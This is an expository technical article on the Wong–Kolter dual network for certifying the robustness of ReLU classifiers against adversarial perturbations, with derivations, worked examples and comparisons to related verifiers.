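# The Wong–Kolter dual network for bounding the outputs of ReLU networks

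## The verification problem and its linear-programming relaxation

The Wong–Kolter dual network is a method for proving that a neural network gives the same answer for every input close to a given one. It applies to classifiers whose neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. For each wrong class, the method runs one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network to compute a number. If none of these numbers is negative, no small change to the input can make the network choose a wrong class. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) introduced the method and used it to train image classifiers that come with such proofs.

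The need for proofs comes from adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. Wong and Kolter trained a small convolutional network in the ordinary way on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and it misclassified 1.07% of the test images. When an attacker could shift each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 81.68%. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that raises the network's loss and, after each step, moves it back inside the allowed range. Although PGD can show that a network is fragile, a failed attack doesn't prove that the network is safe, because a better attack may succeed. New attacks have often broken defences that looked successful on publication, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural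 Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

### The network, the ball and the margin

In Wong and Kolter's notation, a network with k layers takes the input z_1 = x and computes

ẑ_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i, for i = 1, …, k−1

z_i = max(ẑ_i, 0), for i = 2, …, k−1

where W_i is a matrix of weights (a convolution also fits this form) and b_i a vector of biases. The pre-activation ẑ_i is what enters the ReLUs of layer i, and z_i is what leaves them. The last layer has no ReLU. Its output ẑ_k holds one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

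The attacker may replace x by x + Δ, where no entry of Δ is larger than ε in absolute value. These inputs form the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x. For an image, this means that every pixel can move by up to ε, independently of the others. Wong and Kolter call the set of all outputs that the network can produce on this ball the adversarial polytope:

Z_ε(x) = { ẑ_k computed from x + Δ : ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε }.

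In a multi-layer network, this set of reachable outputs is generally not convex. Two outputs may both be reachable while a point on the straight line between them is not, which makes the worst output hard to find.

Robustness depends on differences between class scores. Let e_j be the vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, and set c = e_true − e_target, where "target" is some wrong class. Then cᵀẑ_k is the margin, the true class's score minus the target's. If the smallest margin over the adversarial polytope is positive, no allowed perturbation can raise the target's score above the true class's. With ten classes there are nine such minimisations, one for each wrong class. If all nine minima are positive, the true class has the highest score everywhere in the ball, and the nine results together certify that input. If any minimum is negative, the perturbation that attains it is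 an adversarial example.

### Why the exact minimum is expensive

A ReLU has two phases, active (z = ẑ) and inactive (z = 0). Once the phase of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and finding the smallest margin becomes a linear program, which minimises a linear expression subject to linear equalities and inequalities. Each linear program can be solved in polynomial time, but the full problem is difficult because n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases.

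*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that avoids trying most of these combinations. It is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines logical search over cases with arithmetic reasoning. It temporarily lets variables violate the ReLU rule, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two phases only when the repairs fail. The solver proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each.

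Katz and colleagues also argued that the general problem is NP-complete, by translating 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause needs at least one of three conditions to hold. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for the conditions that hold and 0 for those that don't, then 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 when the clause is satisfied and 0 otherwise. So one ReLU can check one clause, and the results can add up to the number of clauses only if some assignment satisfies them all.

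That argument had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. Network inputs are real numbers, and the part of the construction meant to force them close to 0 or 1 also allowed other values. They replaced it with ReLUs that compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant.

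The simple method of listing every region of input space on which the network is linear takes time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs and layers. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this method is essentially the best possible, under a standard assumption about how long 3-SAT takes. Approximating a network's maximum output to within any fixed factor is also NP-hard, so no fast method can guarantee that accuracy on every network unless P = NP. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights. Under standard assumptions, exact verification stays hard even after random noise is added to every weight and bias of a worst-case network. None of these theorems covers the typical trained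 network, which may be much easier to verify.

Exact solvers do better in practice than the theory might suggest, and they rely mainly on bounds on each neuron's pre-activation ẑ. A neuron's activation bounds are numbers ℓ and u such that ℓ ≤ ẑ ≤ u for every allowed input. If ℓ ≥ 0, the ReLU is always active, and if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive. In both cases the neuron is stable and behaves linearly over the whole ball. The solver has to choose a phase only for unstable neurons, those with ℓ < 0 < u.

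Tjeng and colleagues express that choice as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a switch a, equal to 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ ẑ − ℓ(1 − a).

The constraints force z = ẑ when a = 1 and z = 0 when a = 0. Stable neurons need no binary variable, and so many neurons were stable that the solver could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, it found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exist for the rest.

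Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, report that MILP verification is fast on networks trained with Wong and Kolter's method and much slower on normally trained ones. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe verification as still an open problem. The program that won the competition, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds with little computation and, where they are too weak, splits the problem into cases. It uses mixed-integer programming only for the smaller networks.

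### Replacing the ReLU with a triangle

The switch a is the only thing that separates the MILP from an ordinary linear program. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the program becomes easy to solve, but z no longer has to equal max(ẑ, 0). To see what remains, note that z ≤ u·a requires a ≥ z/u. Since ℓ is negative, the last inequality is loosest when a is as small as possible. Putting a = z/u into it gives z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), and the switch has disappeared. Three inequalities are left, which Wong and Kolter write as

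z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, −uẑ + (u − ℓ)z ≤ −uℓ.

These constraints enclose a triangle when ẑ is plotted on the horizontal axis and z on the vertical axis. The two lower edges are the graph of the ReLU between ℓ and u, and the upper edge is the line joining its values at those bounds. This region, called the triangle relaxation, is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between ℓ and u.

If ℓ = −1 and u = 3, the third inequality becomes −3ẑ + 4z ≤ 3, and the corners of the triangle are (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (3, 3). At ẑ = 0, a ReLU outputs z = 0, but the triangle allows any z from 0 to 0.75. At ẑ = 1, the triangle allows any z from 1 to 1.5. It allows only the correct value at ẑ = −1 and ẑ = 3.

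Ehlers (2017) had already used the same three inequalities in an exact solver, described in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. The solver searches over the phases of the neurons and uses the triangle relaxation for neurons whose phases it has not yet fixed. If the resulting linear program has no solution, the solver can discard every assignment of phases that extends the current partial one. Wong and Kolter use the relaxation without the search.

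### The full linear program

Relaxing every unstable neuron in this way turns the search for the smallest margin into a single linear program. It minimises cᵀẑ_k over all the variables z and ẑ, subject to:

- x − ε ≤ z_1 ≤ x + ε, for every entry of the input
- ẑ_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i, for every layer
- z = 0, for every stable inactive neuron
- z = ẑ, for every stable active neuron
- z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and −uẑ + (u − ℓ)z ≤ −uℓ, for every unstable neuron, each with its own ℓ and u

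The outputs ẑ_k that these constraints permit form the convex outer polytope. It contains the whole adversarial polytope, because the values that the real network computes on any allowed input satisfy all of the program's constraints. The minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, so if the linear program's minimum is positive, the true minimum is too, and the certificate is sound. The true minimum can also be positive when the linear program's is not, because the program may reach its minimum at a point that no real input produces.

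A network with one input shows how. Let the input t lie between −ε and ε, let two hidden neurons have pre-activations 2t and t, and let the margin be

max(2t, 0) − max(t, 0) + ¼.

The margin is ¼ for negative t and t + ¼ otherwise, so the network is robust for every ε. In the linear program, the second neuron can be as large as (t + ε)/2. At t = 0, the first neuron can be 0 while the second is ε/2, which gives a margin of ¼ − ε/2. For ε = 1 this margin is −¼, so the certificate fails even though the network is robust. For any ε below ½, the relaxed minimum is positive and the certificate succeeds.

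The loss in this example comes from how the neurons combine. All three corners of a triangle lie on the graph of the ReLU, and a linear expression over a triangle reaches its minimum at a corner, so relaxing a single neuron with exact bounds causes no loss. But the first neuron keeps the margin low at t = 0, while the second would need t = ε/2 to reach ε/2 without the relaxation, and no single input meets both conditions. Larger balls loosen the relaxation because more neurons become unstable and each triangle grows. Wong and Kolter drew both polytopes for random networks with two inputs and two outputs. The polytopes nearly coincided for small ε, but the outer one fit much less tightly as ε rose.

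### Weak duality

Even a relaxed program takes time to solve, and a minimisation stopped early cannot be used for a proof, because there may be a point with a lower margin than the one found. The dual problem instead gives lower bounds on the minimum.

Take the triangle with ℓ = −1 and u = 3 again, and suppose the task is to minimise ẑ − 2z over it. The three inequalities say that z, z − ẑ and 3 + 3ẑ − 4z are never negative. Multiply them by weights μ, τ and λ, none of them negative, and add up the results. The total cannot be negative either. With μ = 1, τ = 5 and λ = 2 it comes to

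z + 5(z − ẑ) + 2(3 + 3ẑ − 4z) = ẑ − 2z + 6,

so ẑ − 2z is at least −6 everywhere in the triangle. The weights μ = 0, τ = 2 and λ = 1 give a total of ẑ − 2z + 3, and with it the better bound of −3. This one is exact, since ẑ − 2z equals −3 at the corner (3, 3).

Finding the best weights is itself a linear program, the dual of the original one. Weights are feasible for the dual if none is negative and the weighted sum of the inequalities matches the original expression apart from a constant. In the example, the feasible choices are λ ≥ 1 with τ = 3λ − 1 and μ = λ − 1, and each proves a lower bound of −3λ. By weak duality, every feasible dual point gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum, so the weights don't have to be the best ones, although poor weights give a weaker bound. Anyone can check the proof by adding up the weighted inequalities.

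The bound from any feasible dual point is at most the minimum of the linear program, which is at most the true smallest margin, which is at most the margin that PGD or any other attack reaches. Over a whole test set, the share of examples on which PGD fools the network is therefore a lower limit on the true robust error, and the share without a certificate is an upper limit, called the robust error bound. For an ordinary network that recognises human activities from sensor data, Wong and Kolter measured a lower limit of 63.82% and an upper limit of 81.56% at ε = 0.05. For the ordinary MNIST network, the upper limit was 100% because no test image received a certificate.

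### Two obstacles

The first obstacle is the number of linear programs. Each example needs one for every wrong class, and each program has about as many variables as the network has activations. MNIST has 60,000 training images and nine wrong classes for each, so a single pass through the training data would require solving 540,000 linear programs. Wong and Kolter trained for 100 passes. Weak duality removes the need to solve these programs to optimality, but each one still needs a feasible dual point, which the dual network computes quickly.

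The second obstacle is that the program requires ℓ and u as inputs, which are not known in advance. Bounds that are too wide are still valid, but they enlarge the triangles. Doubling both numbers in the example, to −2 and 6, doubles the error allowed at ẑ = 0 from 0.75 to 1.5. Wide bounds can also make a stable neuron look unstable. Ehlers started with interval arithmetic, which takes little computation, and then tightened the bounds by solving two linear programs per neuron, one for the lowest value and one for the highest. Salman and colleagues point out that this could mean solving millions of programs for a practical network. The bounds also have to be computed layer by layer, because a neuron's range depends on the triangles in all earlier layers.

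## The dual of the linear program as a backward pass

Given valid activation bounds ℓ and u for every neuron, the linear program is fully specified, and any feasible point of its dual gives a lower bound on the margin. Theorem 1 of Wong and Kolter shows how to compute such points without a solver. The computation starts with the vector −c at the output and works back to the input, multiplying by the transpose of each weight matrix and applying a simple rule at each neuron. The values computed along the way are dual variables, and a short formula gives the bound J from them.

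The proof uses the same kind of weighted sum that bounded ẑ − 2z over a single triangle, but includes every constraint in the network. The weights in one layer almost completely determine the weights in the layer before it.

### A multiplier for every constraint

Wong and Kolter give each constraint of the linear program its own weight, or multiplier:

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| ẑ_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i | ν_{i+1}, of either sign |
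| z_1 ≤ x + ε | ξ⁺ ≥ 0 |
| z_1 ≥ x − ε | ξ⁻ ≥ 0 |
| z ≥ 0, at an unstable neuron | μ ≥ 0 |
| z ≥ ẑ, at an unstable neuron | τ ≥ 0 |
| −uẑ + (u − ℓ)z ≤ −uℓ, at an unstable neuron | λ ≥ 0 |

An equation can have a multiplier of either sign because its two sides differ by zero. Adding all the weighted constraints to the margin gives the Lagrangian:

L = cᵀẑ_k + Σ_i ν_{i+1}ᵀ(ẑ_{i+1} − W_i z_i − b_i) + (ξ⁺)ᵀ(z_1 − x − ε) + (ξ⁻)ᵀ(x − ε − z_1) + Σ [ −μz + τ(ẑ − z) + λ(−uẑ + (u − ℓ)z + uℓ) ],

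where the last sum runs over the unstable neurons.

The added terms are never positive where the constraints hold, so L is at most cᵀẑ_k there. If the multipliers also make every z and ẑ cancel out of L, then L is a constant that bounds the margin from below.

L is linear in each variable, so the variables cancel when all their coefficients are zero. This gives the constraints of the dual program:

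- The output ẑ_k has the coefficient c + ν_k, so ν_k = −c.
- At an unstable neuron j of layer i, the coefficient of z vanishes if (u − ℓ)λ − μ − τ = (W_iᵀν_{i+1})_j.
- At the same neuron, the coefficient of ẑ vanishes if ν_{i,j} = uλ − τ.
- The input z_1 drops out if ξ⁺ − ξ⁻ = W_1ᵀν_2.

Stable neurons need no μ, τ or λ. At an active neuron, z and ẑ are the same variable, and setting its coefficient to zero gives ν_{i,j} = (W_iᵀν_{i+1})_j. At an inactive neuron, z is zero and only ẑ remains. Its coefficient is ν_{i,j}, which is also set to zero.

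The paper has μ instead of τ in the third condition. This is a misprint, because μ is the multiplier for the constraint z ≥ 0, which does not contain ẑ, so μ cannot affect the coefficient of ẑ.

After the variables have cancelled, L equals

−Σ_i ν_{i+1}ᵀb_i − (x + ε)ᵀξ⁺ + (x − ε)ᵀξ⁻ + Σ uℓλ.

The dual program maximises this expression over all multipliers that meet the conditions above. It is still a linear program with about as many variables as the original, so taking the dual does not by itself make the problem easier.

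### Removing the triangle's multipliers

Fixing ν_{i+1} also fixes the product W_iᵀν_{i+1}, which Wong and Kolter write as ν̂_i. If a rule then supplied λ, μ and τ for the neurons of layer i, the third condition would give ν_i, and the calculation could move back another layer.

At an unstable neuron, the condition to meet is

(u − ℓ)λ − (μ + τ) = ν̂.

Both (u − ℓ)λ and μ + τ must be non-negative, and their difference must be ν̂. Write [a]₊ = max(a, 0) for the positive part of a number and [a]₋ = max(−a, 0) for its negative part. Both parts are non-negative, and a = [a]₊ − [a]₋. One way to meet the condition is therefore

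(u − ℓ)λ = [ν̂]₊ and μ + τ = [ν̂]₋.

So if ν̂ is positive, only the upper edge of the triangle gets any weight, and if ν̂ is negative, only the lower edges do.

Other splits exist, because adding the same amount to both quantities leaves the difference unchanged. Wong and Kolter rule them out by complementary slackness, under which an inequality can have a non-zero multiplier at an optimal solution only if it holds with equality. The upper edge meets the lower edges only at the corners ẑ = ℓ and ẑ = u, so between those corners either λ or μ + τ is zero. At the corners, both can be positive. For instance, the best weights for ẑ − 2z were λ = 1 and τ = 2, because the minimum lay at the corner (3, 3). In some such cases the dual network cannot reach the minimum of the linear program, but its bound remains valid because the split always satisfies the dual constraints.

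One choice is left. When ν̂ is negative, μ and τ have to add up to [ν̂]₋, but the constraints don't say how much goes to each. Let α be the share that goes to τ, so that τ = α[ν̂]₋ and μ = (1 − α)[ν̂]₋ for some α between 0 and 1. Putting these values and λ = [ν̂]₊/(u − ℓ) into ν = uλ − τ gives

ν = u/(u − ℓ) · [ν̂]₊ − α[ν̂]₋.

The rule no longer contains any of the three multipliers. For a neuron with ℓ = −1 and u = 3, it gives ν = 1.5 when ν̂ = 2. When ν̂ = −2, ν can be anything from −2 to 0, depending on α.

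The sign in front of α depends on the definition of [a]₋. Wong and Kolter's appendix has a plus sign in one place, which would be right if [a]₋ meant min(a, 0). Salman and colleagues do define it that way, so their version of the rule has a plus sign.

The multipliers of the input box are eliminated in the same way. They must satisfy ξ⁺ − ξ⁻ = ν̂_1, and the choice ξ⁺ = [ν̂_1]₊ and ξ⁻ = [ν̂_1]₋ is optimal here because raising both multipliers of one input by t lowers the objective by 2εt.

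### The dual network

Put together, these rules form a network that runs from the output to the input:

ν_k = −c

ν̂_i = W_iᵀν_{i+1}, for i = k−1, …, 1

and, for every neuron j in layers k−1 to 2,

- ν_{i,j} = 0, if the neuron is inactive
- ν_{i,j} = ν̂_{i,j}, if it is active
- ν_{i,j} = u/(u − ℓ) · [ν̂_{i,j}]₊ − α_{i,j}[ν̂_{i,j}]₋, if it is unstable, with that neuron's own ℓ and u.

The objective of the dual program becomes

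J = −Σ_{i=1}^{k−1} ν_{i+1}ᵀb_i − xᵀν̂_1 − ε‖ν̂_1‖₁ + Σ_{i=2}^{k−1} Σ_{j unstable} ℓ_{i,j}[ν_{i,j}]₊,

where ‖ν̂_1‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of ν̂_1. The last term is the old Σ uℓλ. When ν̂ is positive, uλ is equal to ν, and when ν̂ is negative, both λ and [ν]₊ are zero.

Theorem 1 states the dual program as the problem of maximising J over the slopes α, each between 0 and 1. There is one slope for each unstable neuron, and no other constraint remains. Any choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so a single pass with arbitrary slopes is already a proof. Wong and Kolter do not search for the best ones. They set

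α = u/(u − ℓ)

at every unstable neuron, the same factor that the rule applies to positive values.

The pass closely resembles backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients. To find the gradient of the margin with respect to the input, backpropagation starts with c, multiplies by W_{k−1}ᵀ, W_{k−2}ᵀ and so on, and at each ReLU multiplies by 1 if the neuron is active at x and by 0 if it isn't. The dual network starts with −c, which only reverses the signs, and treats stable neurons the same way. At unstable neurons, backpropagation uses the phase at x, but a bound for the whole ball has to allow for both phases. The dual network therefore multiplies positive values by u/(u − ℓ), the fraction of the interval from ℓ to u that lies above zero, and negative values by α. Wong and Kolter compare this to a leaky ReLU, an activation function that scales negative numbers down instead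 of setting them to zero. The pass takes the same number of matrix multiplications as computing a gradient.

If no neuron is unstable, −ν̂_1 is the ordinary gradient of the margin and the last term of J is zero. J is then the margin at x minus ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which is the exact minimum of the margin over the ball because the network is linear there. With no hidden layers, this formula reduces to the known result from robust optimisation that making a linear classifier robust to ℓ∞ perturbations amounts to an ℓ1 penalty on its weights.

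*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey comparing verification methods, also identifies the dual variables with the gradients that backpropagation computes. When some neurons are unstable, the dual variables are the gradients of a linear function that stands in for the network, and that function explains the terms of J.

### What the terms of J measure

The entry −ν̂_{i,j} measures how much the margin changes in the stand-in function when z_{i,j} rises by one unit. If ν̂_{i,j} is positive, a larger z lowers the margin, so the worst case is the largest z that the triangle allows, and the stand-in replaces the ReLU with the upper edge, z = u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ). If ν̂_{i,j} is negative, a smaller z lowers the margin, and the stand-in uses the line z = αẑ, which never rises above the ReLU as long as the slope α lies between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives z = 0, and setting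 α = 1 gives z = ẑ.

With every unstable ReLU replaced in this way, the margin at any allowed input x′ satisfies

margin(x′) ≥ −ν̂_1ᵀx′ − Σ_i ν_{i+1}ᵀb_i + Σ ℓ[ν]₊.

The right-hand side is linear in x′, and J is its minimum over the ball.

The bias term sums the layers' biases, each weighted by its effect on the margin. The term −xᵀν̂_1 is the contribution of the unperturbed input. If every neuron is stable, these two terms sum to exactly the margin at x.

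The term −ε‖ν̂_1‖₁ accounts for the largest decrease an attacker can cause in the linear function. Moving pixel j by ε in the harmful direction lowers the function by ε|ν̂_{1,j}|. An ℓ∞ ball allows every pixel to move by ε at once, so these decreases add up to ε‖ν̂_1‖₁.

Only the last term comes from the relaxation itself. At ẑ = 0, the upper edge of the triangle has height −uℓ/(u − ℓ) instead of 0. When ν̂ is positive, this height adds the negative term ν̂ · uℓ/(u − ℓ) = ℓν to the bound. For ℓ = −1 and u = 3, the height is 0.75, so a neuron with ν̂ = 2 lowers the bound by 1.5. Neurons with negative ν̂ add nothing to this term because their line passes through the origin. They can still weaken the bound indirectly, since α affects ν and therefore everything the pass computes in earlier layers.

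### A network with two hidden neurons

A small network shows the whole calculation. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases:

W_1 = [[1, 1], [1, −1]], W_2 = [1, 1].

The example network outputs max(x_1 + x_2, 0) + max(x_1 − x_2, 0), where x_1 and x_2 here denote the two input values. Let the unperturbed input be (0, 0) and ε = 1. Each pre-activation is a sum or difference of two numbers between −1 and 1, so both hidden neurons have ℓ = −2 and u = 2. Both are unstable, and the fixed slope is 2/(2 + 2) = ½.

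With c = 1, J is a lower bound on the output. With c = −1, J is a lower bound on the negated output, so −J is an upper bound on the output.

| Step | c = 1 | c = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| ν_3 = −c | −1 | 1 |
| ν̂_2 = W_2ᵀν_3 | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| ν_2, after the unstable neurons | (−½, −½) | (½, ½) |
| ν̂_1 = W_1ᵀν_2 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| −ε‖ν̂_1‖₁ | −1 | −1 |
| Σ ℓ[ν_2]₊ | 0 | −2 |
| J | −1 | −3 |

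The bias terms and the terms with x are zero, so the output lies between −1 and 3 for every allowed input. The true range is 0 to 2.

Both results are easy to check without duality. A ReLU with bounds −2 and 2 never falls below the line ½ẑ, so the output is at least ½(x_1 + x_2) + ½(x_1 − x_2) = x_1, which is at least −1. The ReLU also never rises above the line ½(ẑ + 2), so the output is at most x_1 + 2, which is at most 3. In both cases x_2 cancels, which is why the second entry of ν̂_1 is zero.

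We can also easily recover the multipliers eliminated in the derivation. For c = −1, each hidden neuron has λ = 1/(2 + 2) = ¼ and μ = τ = 0. Together, the two neurons add 2 · uℓλ = 2 · (−4) · ¼ = −2 to the dual objective, which matches the penalty in the table. For c = 1, λ = 0 and μ = τ = ½.

### Other perturbation sets

The shape of the ball enters the derivation only through the input. For a general ball, the last step is to minimise −ν̂_1ᵀ(x + Δ) over all Δ whose ℓp norm is at most ε. By the definition of the dual norm, the result is

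−xᵀν̂_1 − ε‖ν̂_1‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For ℓ∞ perturbations, q is 1. For ℓ2 perturbations, which limit the Euclidean length of Δ, q is 2. For ℓ1 perturbations, which limit the total change over all pixels, q is ∞ and the norm is the largest absolute entry of ν̂_1. The rest of the dual network keeps its form. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) prove the same for any norm. They also allow other input sets, provided that one can bound the corresponding minimum over the set.

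The activation bounds must also be valid for the new ball. Suppose the two inputs of the example may move within a circle of radius 1 instead of a square. The pre-activations then lie between −√2 and √2. The fixed slope is still ½, so the backward pass gives the same ν̂_1, and its Euclidean norm is again 1. The lower bound stays at −1, but the upper bound falls from 3 to 1 + √2, about 2.41, because the triangles are smaller.

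### What the fixed slope simplifies

With α = u/(u − ℓ), an unstable neuron multiplies ν̂ by the same number whether ν̂ is positive or negative. The rule for all neurons becomes

ν_i = D_i ν̂_i,

where D_i is a diagonal matrix with 0 for inactive neurons, 1 for active ones and u/(u − ℓ) for unstable ones. The whole pass is then a product of matrices applied to c. J itself is not linear in c, since it contains a norm and positive parts, but everything that goes into it is.

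Linearity saves work when many directions c need a bound. The columns for c = 1 and c = −1 in the table are negatives of each other until the final terms, so one pass would have sufficed for both. With any other slopes, reversing c changes the factors at the unstable neurons, and each direction needs its own pass.

The fixed slope also makes the lower line z = αẑ parallel to the upper edge of the triangle, so the relaxed neuron lies in a strip between two parallel lines. Salman and colleagues show that the resulting bounds are the same as those of Fast-Lin, a verifier that substitutes such lines layer by layer without using duality.

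*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) states the general result that, under mild conditions, if each activation has exactly one upper and one lower line, backward substitution gives the same bound as solving the linear program with those lines.

### The justification by conjugate functions

Wong and Kolter give a second derivation of the dual, which treats each neuron as a separate small problem. In the Lagrangian, before any triangle constraints are added, the terms that involve one hidden neuron are

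νẑ − ν̂z.

The paper uses conjugate functions to minimise this expression over the triangle directly, instead of attaching multipliers to the triangle's three sides. The conjugate of a function f is f*(y) = max over v of yᵀv − f(v). If f is 0 inside the triangle and infinite outside, its conjugate at (−ν, ν̂) is the largest value of −νẑ + ν̂z over the triangle. The neuron contributes the negative of that value to the bound.

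The minimum lies at one of the corners (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which gives

contribution = min( ℓν, 0, u(ν − ν̂) ).

This formula holds for every pair ν and ν̂, and the dual network's rule comes from it. Suppose that ν̂ is positive. Raising ν lowers ℓν, because ℓ is negative, and raises u(ν − ν̂), so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at ν = uν̂/(u − ℓ). For ℓ = −1, u = 3 and ν̂ = 2, this value is ν = 1.5, and the contribution is −1.5. Choosing ν = 1 instead gives −3, the minimum of ẑ − 2z found earlier for this triangle.

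If ν̂ is negative, the contribution is at most zero. It equals zero whenever ν lies between ν̂ and 0, so ν = αν̂ with α between 0 and 1. The dual network therefore always uses a ν that is best for the neuron taken alone. Salman and colleagues call this strategy greedy and the resulting value suboptimal for unstable neurons, since a different ν might reduce this neuron's contribution but increase those of earlier layers by more.

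The argument in the paper's appendix does not justify choosing α = u/(u − ℓ) over other slopes. Wong and Kolter describe this value as the largest slope that adds no further penalty, but the largest such slope is 1. The penalty they mean comes from the corner (u, u), where −νẑ + ν̂z equals u(ν̂ − ν). For negative ν̂ and ν = αν̂, this is (1 − α)uν̂, which is zero or negative for every α up to 1. The origin always gives 0, so the corner cannot raise the maximum for any of these slopes.

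A shorter derivation by Wong and colleagues does lead to that value. It replaces the triangle with the origin and the complete line through the upper edge, extended without limit in both directions. Along this line, −νẑ + ν̂z grows without bound in one direction or the other unless the coefficient of ẑ is zero, which requires

ν = u/(u − ℓ) · ν̂

for both signs of ν̂. The maximum is then −ℓ[ν]₊, exactly the penalty in J. The fixed slope is thus the only one that works if the derivation ignores where the upper edge ends. That makes it a natural choice for a linear pass, but it doesn't make it the slope with the highest J.

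### Choosing other slopes

How much α matters depends on the signs of the entries of ν̂ in the backward pass. In the two-neuron example with c = −1, both entries of ν̂_2 are positive, so J is −3 regardless of the slopes. With c = 1, both entries are negative, and J is −2 times the larger slope. The fixed slope gives −1, a slope of 1 at both neurons gives −2, and a slope of 0 at both gives 0, which is the true minimum.

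Zero is not always the best choice. The earlier network with one input t between −ε and ε had the margin

max(2t, 0) − max(t, 0) + ¼.

Here ν̂_2 = (−1, 1). The second neuron has ν = ½ and a penalty of −ε/2. The first has ν = −α, so ν̂_1 = ½ − 2α and

J = ¼ − ε|½ − 2α| − ε/2.

The fixed slope ½ and a slope of 0 both give J = ¼ − ε, and a slope of 1 gives ¼ − 2ε. The best slope is α = ¼, which gives J = ¼ − ε/2, the minimum of the linear program. With that slope, the lower line for the first neuron is t/2, which cancels the t/2 in the upper line for the second. The best slope certifies the network for ε up to ½, while the fixed slope certifies it only up to ¼.

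If the best slope is strictly between 0 and 1, both μ and τ are positive. Complementary slackness then requires z = 0 and z = ẑ at the optimum, so the neuron sits at the kink of the ReLU. Wong and Kolter expected such cases to be relatively rare. In the one-input network, the linear program reaches its minimum at t = 0, which is the kink of the first neuron.

Searching for good slopes is harder than evaluating J. With a single hidden layer, J is a concave function of the slopes, so any local maximum is global. In deeper networks, the slopes of different layers multiply one another, and J is no longer concave. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) notes that Wong and Kolter's formulation, by writing the dual as a kind of backpropagation, lets the bound become part of training but turns a convex optimisation into a nonconvex one. That paper instead uses an unconstrained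 convex dual, and shows that for ReLU networks it is equivalent to the dual of the same linear program.

The backward pass can also supply a starting point for such methods. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) derives another dual and shows how to convert Wong and Kolter's solution into a solution of that dual with the same bound.

Other verifiers use the same backward pass with different slopes. CROWN sets the slope of each lower line to 1 if u ≥ |ℓ| and to 0 otherwise, as *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Of the two lines, this choice gives the one closer to the ReLU over the interval as a whole. The rule uses only the neuron's own bounds, so it cannot find the slope of ¼ in the one-input example.

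α-CROWN treats the slopes as variables and improves them by gradient steps, moving any slope that leaves the interval from 0 to 1 back inside. It uses separate slopes for the lower and the upper bound on a quantity, because the best values may differ. The method needs repeated passes where Wong and Kolter need one. Since every intermediate set of slopes gives a valid bound, it can stop at any time, and failing to find the global maximum costs only tightness.

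*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes α-CROWN as a recursion that matches Theorem 1 step by step. To bound a linear function of one layer's outputs, α-CROWN replaces the ReLUs with linear lower bounds that depend on α, multiplies the new coefficients by the transposed weight matrix, and repeats the process at the previous layer. The constants left over at each step are the bias terms and penalties of J.

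*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) still uses the fixed slope u/(u − ℓ), in a similar backward rule that it derives from complementary slackness. It also splits the problem into cases, so it does not have to rely on the bound from a single pass.

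## Computing activation bounds layer by layer

The dual network needs the activation bounds ℓ and u, which appear in both the rule for unstable neurons and the last term of J. Wong and Kolter compute these bounds with the dual network itself. J is a lower bound on any linear function of a network's output, and cutting the network off after layer i+1 makes its output the vector of pre-activations ẑ_{i+1}. Passes with c = e_j and c = −e_j then give the lower and upper bounds on neuron j's pre-activation, just as c = 1 and c = −1 did for the output of the two-neuron network.

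Running the dual network with c = I and c = −I bounds every neuron in the layer at once, because the columns of the identity matrix I are e_1, e_2 and so on.

The last layer of the cut-off network has no ReLU, so these two runs use only the bounds of layers 2 to i. The computation can therefore start at the first hidden layer, which needs no earlier bounds, and work forwards. Each layer's bounds determine which of its neurons are stable and set the slopes of the others for the next layer's pass. If the earlier bounds hold for every allowed input, the new ones do too. However, a loose bound in an early layer makes the bounds of later layers looser, which Salman and colleagues list as one of the main weaknesses of such methods.

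### Algorithm 1

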